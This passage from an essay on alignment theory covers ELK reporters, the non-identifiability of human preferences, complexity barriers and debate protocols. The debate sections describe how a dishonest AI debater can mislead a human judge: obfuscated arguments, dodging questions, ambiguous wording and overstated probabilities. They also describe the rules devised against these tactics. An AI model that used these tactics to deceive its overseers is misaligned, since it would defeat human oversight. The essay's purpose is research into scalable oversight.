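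Escaping the argument requires giving up its assumption or changing what a definition may contain. Zagzebski lists three options: justification could guarantee truth, it could be so loosely connected to truth that we accept lucky true beliefs as knowledge, or the definition could mention luck explicitly. *게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* (2015), a Korean article on Gettier cases, objects that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing them. Only the claim that it isn't sufficient threatens the proof, which needs the recipe to produce at least one counterexample to each definition, not every possible counterexample.

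ARC's "you get what you train for" strategy is close to a recipe of this kind, but it shows only that some dishonest reporter could score well. The breaker also has to show that training could find this reporter at least as easily as the honest one, whereas Zagzebski's critic only has to describe a possible case. A proof based on ARC's strategy would have to show that every loss in the class has a dishonest reporter that scores well and takes little enough computation.

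### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

A quantity is non-identifiable if different values would produce the same data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a non-identifiability result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess probably wanted to win, but the moves alone don't establish this.

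They describe a person using three mathematical objects. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The policy *π* gives the action that the person actually takes in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner-reward pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

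*p(R)* = *π*.

The argument assumes the AI knows the person's policy *π* completely, so watching the person for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with *π* when paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs *π*.

Consider Sam, who plays chess and often loses by overlooking threats. At least five pairs fit everything he does:

| Pair | What Sam wants | How he chooses |
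|---|---|---|
| (*p*, *R*) | To win | Pursues what he wants, with oversights |
| (*p*_π, 0) | Nothing | Makes these moves whatever he wants |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | To make exactly the moves he makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | To avoid exactly the moves he makes | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| (−*p*, −*R*) | To lose | Pursues the opposite of what he wants, with the same oversights |

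Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate pairs. *R*_π is 1 for the move Sam makes and 0 for any other, so a planner that picks the highest reward reproduces his play. In the last row, the planner −*p* treats any reward function as if it were its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p(R)* = *π*.

An AI that accepted the last row would help Sam lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad such mistakes can be using regret, the difference between the reward a policy gets and the most any policy could have got. An earlier theorem implies that whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible, and Sam's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

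### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has two steps:

- Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives *π*. So *K(π)* is at most *K(p, R)* plus the few bits needed for that operation.
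- The policy is nearly enough to produce each degenerate pair. For example, it takes only a short instruction to turn *π* into the planner that always outputs *π*. So the complexity of a degenerate pair is at most *K(π)* plus a few bits.

Together, these steps show that a degenerate pair can be only slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the extra operations take 500 bits, and the reasonable account of Sam is 20,000 bits longer than the simplest pair. The degenerate pairs are then at least 19,500 bits shorter than the reasonable one. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, each degenerate pair is at least 2¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the reasonable one under the prior. These figures are made up, but the number of bits needed for the extra operations does not depend on how complicated Sam is.

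The reasonable pair and its negative are also about equally complex, since adding two minus signs takes hardly any code. This is enough to show that an AI can't use simplicity to tell whether Sam wants to win or lose.

Both results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" encodes the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, one in which the basic operations are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

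They argue that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture and don't prove it. A proof would need a definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the original problem. Their evidence is that separating preferences from mistakes takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to specify the size of the error for each product. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind. This is persuasive, but the result about negatives is more secure because it doesn't depend on how complex the reasonable pair is.

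Science also has theories that no data can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which shares an author with that paper, compares general relativity with a rival that makes identical predictions. Evidence never changes their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because both theories give the right forecasts. The ambiguity does matter for preferences, because an AI acts on the reward function it infers, and an AI that promotes *R* behaves very differently from one that promotes −*R*.

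### Comparison with the two reporters

This resembles ELK, where a direct translator and a human simulator fit the same training data and a preference for simple reporters may select the wrong one. The two reporters answer some questions differently after training, so a correct label on one of those questions would distinguish them. The preference problem is harder in this respect, because the planner-reward pairs agree on everything the person would ever do, so no observation of behaviour could distinguish them.

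The complexity argument is also stronger for preferences than for honest reporting. Any account of a person's behaviour can be turned into a degenerate one by adding a small, fixed number of bits. Nobody has a general construction that turns an honest reporter into a simpler dishonest one, and whether a human simulator is simpler than the direct translator depends on the sizes of the models.

An ELK method can also read the predictor's internal state, but Armstrong and Mindermann's AI sees only behaviour, so their theorem doesn't cover a method that examines how a person's brain produces decisions. It's unclear how much such a method would help, since somebody would still have to say which brain processes count as wanting and which as making mistakes.

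Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

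If we assume that adults usually get what they want in simple choices, then someone who reaches for tea when offered tea or coffee probably wants tea. This modest assumption is enough to exclude the negative pair, at least for simple choices. But the assumption needs to be right, because an AI that assumes people are rational except for random errors will misread someone who repeatedly makes the same mistake, and it may be very confident in the wrong answer.

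This reply accepts the theorem and makes it more useful. The theorem shows that a method needs some assumption beyond simplicity, so a builder can look for the weakest assumption that works. This is close to what Christiano hoped an account of impossibility would provide for alignment in general.

### A barrier limits techniques

In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why so many attempts to settle whether P equals NP had failed. P is the class of yes-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right hint. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

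Baker, Gill and Solovay imagined giving computers an oracle, a device that instantly answers any question of one fixed type. They noticed that the standard methods of proof still worked when every computer in the argument had the same oracle. For example, if one machine can simulate another step by step, it can still do so when both consult an oracle. Computer scientists say that such proofs relativize. A relativizing proof that P and NP are equal, or that they differ, would establish the same result with any oracle. So Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle with which P and NP are equal and another with which they differ.

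The oracle that makes them equal answers any question a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Hints are useless with this oracle, because a computer with that much memory could try every hint in turn and work out the oracle's answers itself. The oracle can therefore already answer any question that hints would help settle.

The oracle that separates them stores a secret list of strings of zeros and ones. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length *n*. A hint makes this easy, because the hint can be a string on the list, which a machine can confirm by asking the oracle one question. Without a hint, a fast machine can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. For *n* = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, and a machine that runs for *n*³ steps can ask about at most a million of them.

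Baker, Gill and Solovay build the list so that every fast machine is wrong at least once. They go through the machines and assign each a new, large enough length *n*. They then check the machine's output when the oracle answers "no" to every query about strings of that length. If the output is that the list contains no string of that length, they add one that the machine didn't query. If the output is that it contains one, they add none.

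No relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. That is a barrier theorem, and it doesn't make either answer less likely.

Later work on interactive proofs between a prover and a weaker verifier showed how to get past such a barrier. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had built an oracle with which these proofs fail for some problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, so no relativizing argument could show that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE. In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues to prove that they do (IP = PSPACE).

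The proof uses arithmetization, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. For example, "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Adding up the polynomial's values over all four combinations gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of ways to make the formula true. The verifier can check a claimed total without adding up every case:

1. The prover claims that the total is 3, and says that summing over *y* alone leaves *x* + 1.
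2. The verifier checks that this expression gives 3 when you add its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 1 and 2.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say *x* = 5, where the prover's expression gives 6. The original polynomial gives 5 at *y* = 0 and 1 at *y* = 1, which also add up to 6.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 4 would have to send a different straight line. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so a random *x* would almost certainly expose the lie. The full method does this arithmetic modulo a large prime and handles one variable at a time.

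Setting *x* = 5 is meaningless when *x* stands for true or false, but the verifier can still do it because it has the formula and can treat it as algebra. An arbitrary oracle only answers questions about zeros and ones and provides no formula to extend to other numbers, so the proof doesn't relativize. Nayebi (2025) points out in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that this matters for debate, where human judgment acts as a black-box oracle and one can't assume that the theorem carries over.

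Arithmetization didn't settle P versus NP. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved a further barrier that covers this technique as well.

If proved, the conjecture about behaviour-only training would be a natural barrier theorem for ELK. It wouldn't rule out that honest reporters exist or that training could find them by other means. Getting past the barrier would mean no longer treating the model as a black box, much as Shamir's proof had to use the formula itself.

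### Reduction to a problem believed hard

Given a new problem, Lynch first tries a reduction. This means showing that a solution to the new problem would solve one that is already known or believed to be unsolvable. A reduction is often the shortest way to prove impossibility, but it is easy to reduce the wrong problem.

In an invented example, a predictor is built from a logical formula with 300 variables and reads each plan as 300 yes-or-no choices, one per variable. It forecasts a diamond if the choices make the formula true, and an empty pedestal otherwise. If an efficient reporter could always answer the question "Is there any plan after which the diamond is safe?", we could find out whether a given formula has a solution by building its predictor and asking the reporter. That problem is as hard as any in NP, so if P and NP differ, no reporter can always answer the question efficiently.

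The reduction is valid but irrelevant to ELK. The predictor tests one plan at a time and never computes whether a good plan exists, so there is no computed answer for the reporter to leave out. A relevant reduction has to build a predictor that computes the answer and uses it. The answer then can't be too hard to compute, so the hard part would have to be finding it among the predictor's other computations or recognizing what it means. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture shows that the search for explanations can lead to recognized questions in complexity theory, but it doesn't provide this reduction.

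### A lower bound on agreement

Some recent alignment results prove a bound directly, without assumptions like "P differs from NP". *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among *N* agents, some human and some AI, about *M* objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one, exchange messages, and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most *ε*, with probability greater than 1 − *δ*.

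Nayebi proves several lower bounds, given here without constant factors. *D* is the number of states for an objective, and *ν* measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

| Setting | What agreement takes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any way of exchanging messages | *M N*² log(1/*ε*) bits |
| Agents first construct shared initial beliefs, and no message changes likelihoods too much | *M N*² [*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)] bits |
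| Agents with limited computation who learn one another's beliefs by sampling | Time proportional to *M* × *e*ᴰ |

The result in the middle row also requires some conditions on what the agents know at the start. The bound in the first row holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

With 100 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the first row gives a bound of 100 × 10² × log₂ 100, or about 66,000 bits. That's roughly 8 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. The bound becomes serious only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for example if every state of a complex world needs its own objective, and the theorem doesn't show that human values require so many.

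The exponential bound assumes a particular sampling procedure and a very rare disagreement. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something with a one-in-a-million chance, an agent will need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi makes the difference exponentially small in *D*, so the number of samples is exponentially large. This is a good reason not to expect uniform testing to find rare disasters, but the bound would not apply to a method that used information about where to look. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

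Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computation, a shared starting point and very lenient tolerances might need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe. This figure comes from an upper bound on the time one procedure takes. It doesn't show that agreement must take anywhere near that long, since a faster procedure might exist.

The theorem has a more basic problem as an explanation of why ELK proposals fail. It assumes that the agents honestly report what they expect, but honest reporting is what ELK is meant to achieve. All the agents also describe the world using the same states, so there is no ontology mismatch. The agents succeed by agreeing, whether or not they are right, so a human simulator would do extremely well by this standard.

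Nayebi defends the model as a best case, arguing that if agreement takes a lot of communication even between ideal agents, then noise, limited computation and deception can only make it harder. This argument is reasonable for a project that needs all these agents to agree on all these objectives. But someone who only wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault has one question and perhaps two agents, so Nayebi's lower bounds are no obstacle to asking it. The practical conclusion, that developers should choose a small set of objectives, is sensible and fits the theorem well.

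A related claim covers only one way of training AI. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *Position* that reinforcement learning from human feedback can't represent diverse human values, stay practical as it scales, and remain robust to attacks and unfamiliar situations all at once. Even if they are right, a developer could give up some of one property to get the other two, or use a different training method.

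### Checking a claimed proof

A correct proof can still address the wrong problem. These questions help check whether the proof explains the failures that led to the conjecture.

1. **Does the formal class contain the proposals that failed?** Go through the record row by row. Friedl and colleagues' theorem, for example, fits a reporter trained only on easy questions, but not one trained with a length penalty, since the penalty breaks ties between reporters that answer equally well.

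2. **Does failure mean the same thing as before?** A theorem may show that a bad outcome is possible, likely or certain, and ARC's worst-case standard requires only a plausible possibility.

3. **Does the AI know the answer in the hard case?** If not, the proof shows a limit on prediction or computation, and ELK might still be solvable.

4. **Which steps are proofs, and which are arguments?** The informal steps often connect the mathematics to people, for example by specifying what counts as a reasonable preference. They need as much scrutiny as the theorem.

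5. **How large is the effect for realistic numbers?** An exponential bound may be harmless if the exponent is 5, and a polynomial one may be prohibitive if the polynomial is *n*²⁰. Check also whether it is a lower bound on every method or an upper bound on one.

6. **Which assumption would a new method violate?** If the method looks inside the model and the theorem covers only behaviour, the theorem gives no reason to reject it. If it satisfies every assumption, the builder should expect it to fail, and an apparent success means that there is a mistake in the proof, in the test or in how somebody matched the method to the theorem.

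## Obfuscated arguments in debate: a conjectured obstruction and a proposed way round it

Unlike the failures in ELK, which came from imagined predictors, a second case, concerning debate, started with people arguing about physics problems. It has since led to theorems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge, who may know far less than either AI, decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the honest AI will win, because a false answer needs a false statement somewhere in its support and the opponent can point the judge to it.

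Complexity theory supports this hope if both debaters play optimally. A judge limited to polynomial time can then correctly answer any question in PSPACE. The judge only has to follow one disputed path through an enormous argument, because each debater knows exactly where the other's argument is weak. But playing this well may take unlimited computation, which no real debater has.

### Human experts in place of AIs

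*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a test of debate that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019 with people in all the roles. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means available. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

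The team worked in a loop much like the game of builder and breaker. They ran debates, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, described each problem as precisely as they could, and changed the rules to fix it. The work would have produced a result if it ended in either a set of rules that held up against the most devious debaters or "a crisp problem that demonstrates why debate is impossible", at least for some class of questions.

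Debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list the tactics that kept recurring and the rules that countered them. These are the main ones:

| Dishonest tactic | Why it worked | Rule that countered it |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Judges lost track of which objections had an answer | Each round is about one disputed claim from the round before |
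| True claims that mislead together | The honest debater had to attack one claim, and none was false | Every round includes the question of which answer the claims support |
| Ambiguous wording | The debater could switch to whichever meaning was convenient | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Repeating a question | The debate never reached a claim the judge could settle | Choosing the next claim costs part of one's score |
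| Overstated probabilities | A claim of 99.99% beats an honest 98% in 98 cases out of 100 | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are |

Cross-examination dealt with dishonest arguments that relied on an ambiguous term. In one example, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase would make the tub overflow if the term means the ice and the air together, but then there is no increase. The honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate which meaning it intended, and the copy can't choose its answer to suit later arguments because it hasn't seen them. For human debaters, who can't be copied, the team suggested questioning a teammate who has seen the debate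 only up to the disputed statement.

The one remaining failure appeared when Barnes was playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't say which step was mistaken.

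### One wrong step in a hundred

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano regarded this as a general tactic, the obfuscated argument. Such an argument is long, and a few wrong steps are enough to make it invalid. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check five. If the honest debater can find the mistake, one check settles the debate. If not, five random checks have only a 5% chance of finding it. Suppose also that an honest argument of the same length has no wrong steps. A judge who starts at even odds and finds five correct steps should then believe that the argument is honest with probability

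1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

To get to 90%, the judge would have to check 89 steps. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the mistake. Isolating one step takes about seven guesses, and the chance of getting them all right is around 1%.

But if the conclusion could be false only when at least 20 of the 100 steps were wrong, ten random checks would have a less than 10% chance of missing every mistake. A judge who found all ten steps correct would be about 91% confident. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough, or robust enough, for random checking to find a flaw.

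The judge can't reject every long and fragile argument, because honest arguments often look that way too. The researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

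### A recipe, and a very large number

Barnes and Christiano also found a recipe for obfuscated arguments. To defend an answer, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both the claim and the implication in the same way.

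In formal logic, the recipe can defend any false statement *F*. Pick a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, it's the second, and if *A* is false, it's the first. To defend "*A*", pick another uncertain statement *B* and assert:

1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If statement 1 is true, then *A*.

When *A* is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on *B*. Doing the same for "if *A*, then *F*" gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, still only one of them false, and the person making the argument doesn't need to know which one.

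The best-known example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a fast test like the ones described earlier, which detect that factors exist without finding them. A dishonest debater replies that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that neither claim looks more doubtful than the other. If the honest debater could reliably say which claim was false, they could find a factor by repeating this with different values of *X*. The security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on such numbers being very hard to factor.

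This makes the failure look much more general. A better physicist might have found the mistake in the physics debates, but in the factoring case two debaters can be certain there is a mistake and still have no feasible way to find it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think that factoring itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than following the primality test, so the failure to find one proves little. They saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments, and as far as they could tell, they could build an argument like this for every physics question they had studied. An expert might still sense that something was wrong, but a reply in the discussion points out that this sense often comes from having solved many similar problems. That experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

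### The obstruction as a conjecture

Barnes and Christiano didn't state a theorem. They wrote that they couldn't see how to distinguish these arguments from honest ones. A version that someone could prove or refute might read:

> For every debate protocol in which the debaters repeatedly split an argument and the judge follows only one path through it, there are questions that both debaters can answer correctly, but for which a debater can feasibly compute a false argument that does about as well as a true one.

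The claim depends on four assumptions:

- A small number of wrong steps is enough to make the argument fail.
- There are too many steps to check them all.
- Neither debater can locate the wrong steps.
- The honest debater can't convince the judge that a capable opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

Amplification faces a similar problem when it splits a task into questions that the model can't answer. Unlike the human simulator, which depends on what people can't see, an obfuscated argument depends on a flaw that even the AIs can't find.

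The record has one clear strength under the tests of genuineness applied to ELK, because the failure occurred in actual debates and didn't depend on what a breaker found plausible. But the evidence came from one team and mostly from one kind of question. When someone asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was that nobody had done so systematically.

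If the conjecture is right, debate loses much of its theoretical appeal. Cross-examination had extended debate's reach from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But with debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano thought we could essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a fast randomized checker can verify a polynomial-length proof.

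### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to stop splitting arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a much simpler exchange:

1. The first debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The second debater can find a mistake by predicting what a person would say about each step of the argument. If the argument takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

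People's judgments vary, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the other AI objects, raters look at that study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in these predictions can add up. With 1,000 judgments, an error of 0.001 in each might change the conclusion completely. The theorem therefore requires that if no judgment's probability changes by more than *δ*, the conclusion's probability changes by less than *Kδ* for some fixed *K*. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², so the method saves few of them unless *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

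This avoids obfuscated arguments only where somebody can write the whole argument out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the remaining cases as an open problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay about extending their model, illustrates how long the whole argument can be. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so that the full explanation has a million steps. If the debaters could expand only one disputed step, they would need about 2,000. But if neither debater knows the answers to the questions in the AI's own steps, the honest one can't tell which step to expand and may have to expand them all.

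The essay considers letting the honest debater test its opponent with a problem whose answer the honest debater already knows. In the factoring case, the honest debater could multiply two primes of its own, show the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, and ask whether the product has a factor in a given interval. This can catch an opponent that only pretends to know the answer. The test has to look like the original problem, or the copy could recognize it as a test and admit ignorance.

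The essay also gives a counterexample using a cryptographic hash function, where nobody can feasibly work backwards from a chosen output to an input. If the question is whether some input gives a fixed output, such as all zeros, the honest debater can't make a test with a known answer either. If the output may vary, the debater can easily make one by picking an input and using its output as the target. The method therefore works for some problems, but the essay doesn't identify a natural class that it covers.

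### Asking for probabilities

The next proposal lets the honest debater express its ignorance accurately. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a prover argues for an answer and an estimator assigns probabilities:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover gets a small initial reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
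2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol draws true or false for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out what the draw implies for the claim above.
4. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
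5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's. Rewards grow from round to round, so a debater caught in a late round loses more than it gained by lying earlier.

To see why this helps, go back to the 100 steps with one mistake that nobody can find. The estimator says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is therefore 99% likely to be right. Its estimates are consistent with one another. Suppose the prover picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and lets the judge decide. The step is right 99 times in 100, which earns the prover 0.01, and wrong once in 100, which costs it 0.99. Its average gain is

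0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

In the older kind of debate, where the opponent has to pick out the wrong step, the prover would have won 99 times in 100.

The theorem extends this to any prover strategy. For each strategy, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and which needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's. A dishonest prover can therefore earn almost nothing by finding fault with the estimates.

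This limit can still be large. With *q* subclaims per round, it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁹⁰ for 100. The debaters therefore have to break a long argument into small groups of subclaims over several rounds. My example with 100 subclaims in one round only illustrates the principle.

### When an honest prover wins

The estimator's strategy also works against a correct argument. If all 100 steps are right, a dishonest estimator can still say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being right. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.01 on each step, so an honest prover gains very little by exposing it.

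The stability assumption rules this out. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. A small *ρ* means that doubting the conclusion requires substantial doubt about the subclaims.

| Argument | Doubt per subclaim that can overturn the conclusion | Smallest possible *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of 100 steps, all needed | 1% | 100 |
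| A majority of 300 studies, 200 of them favourable | 25% for each favourable study | 4 |
| A majority of 10 studies, all favourable | 50% | 2 |

The middle row is a version of the paper's example, in which two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, an estimator has to discredit 50 of the 200 favourable studies. If it chooses them at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited, and the prover can win a substantial reward by picking one.

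The guarantee for honest provers also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument. If it can, and the argument is stable, then over *d* levels of splitting it earns at least

1 / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

on average, whatever the estimator does. Against the best estimator, a prover that gives the right answer only some of the time earns at most that fraction of this amount, plus a small error term. With *ρ* = 2 and *d* = 5, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, and one that is right half the time earns at most about 1/128. Training then needs on the order of 2⁵ = 32 debates to get a useful signal. If an opponent picked among ten subclaims at random in each of five rounds, it would find a single mistake about once in 100,000 debates.

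The protocol stops dishonest provers even without the stability assumption, but it is less useful when a prover knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, because it rejects that argument. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

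The first preprint defined the stability assumption using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others), which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. They became coauthors of the revised version, dated July 2026.

### What became of the obstruction

The obstruction combined two claims. The first was that a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument in any protocol that splits arguments, which is false within the theorem's model. The second was that no such protocol can distinguish a true argument from a false one when both are long and fragile. Prover-estimator debate does not refute this second claim, because it rejects both arguments. It therefore fails by rejecting some true arguments rather than by accepting false ones, and stability is a precise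 condition under which an honest prover can avoid that failure.

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which announced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up tasks. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Another participant asked whether she had already expected the problem to affect only honest arguments, or thought the proof that a small estimator exists was too weak to matter in practice.

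The second worry seems serious. The proof constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. These corrections require the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find it. The Fermat test showed the same gap between a distinguisher existing and someone finding it.

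In early experiments, researchers trained language models with this protocol on long reading tasks and found that it failed. They argued that a lack of scale was not the only cause, and attributed the failure to a mismatch between what the theorem assumes and how gradient-based training behaves. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is a reason not to treat the guarantee as a prediction about trained models. The guarantee is also about average payoffs, so even in theory it falls short of ARC's worst-case standard. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published about a month before the protocol, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs. The protocol offers a theoretical solution for stable arguments, but the early experiments suggest that this isn't yet enough in training.

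We don't know whether stability is necessary. Another protocol might accept some fragile but true arguments, perhaps because obfuscated arguments are possible only in circumstances that people can recognize. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested this, observing that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard in other cases, and the debaters may know that it is hard.

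A reply in the same discussion describes milder cases, such as a request for the best option of some kind, where more searching tends to find a better answer. In those cases, the judge could give one debater more computation and see whether the answer changes. Factoring is different because a debater who doesn't find a factor has made almost no useful progress. The reply concludes that someone would have to prove that gaps this wide occur only alongside extra structure that a protocol can use. The trapdoor test uses such structure in the factoring case, but it isn't always available, as the hash function example shows.
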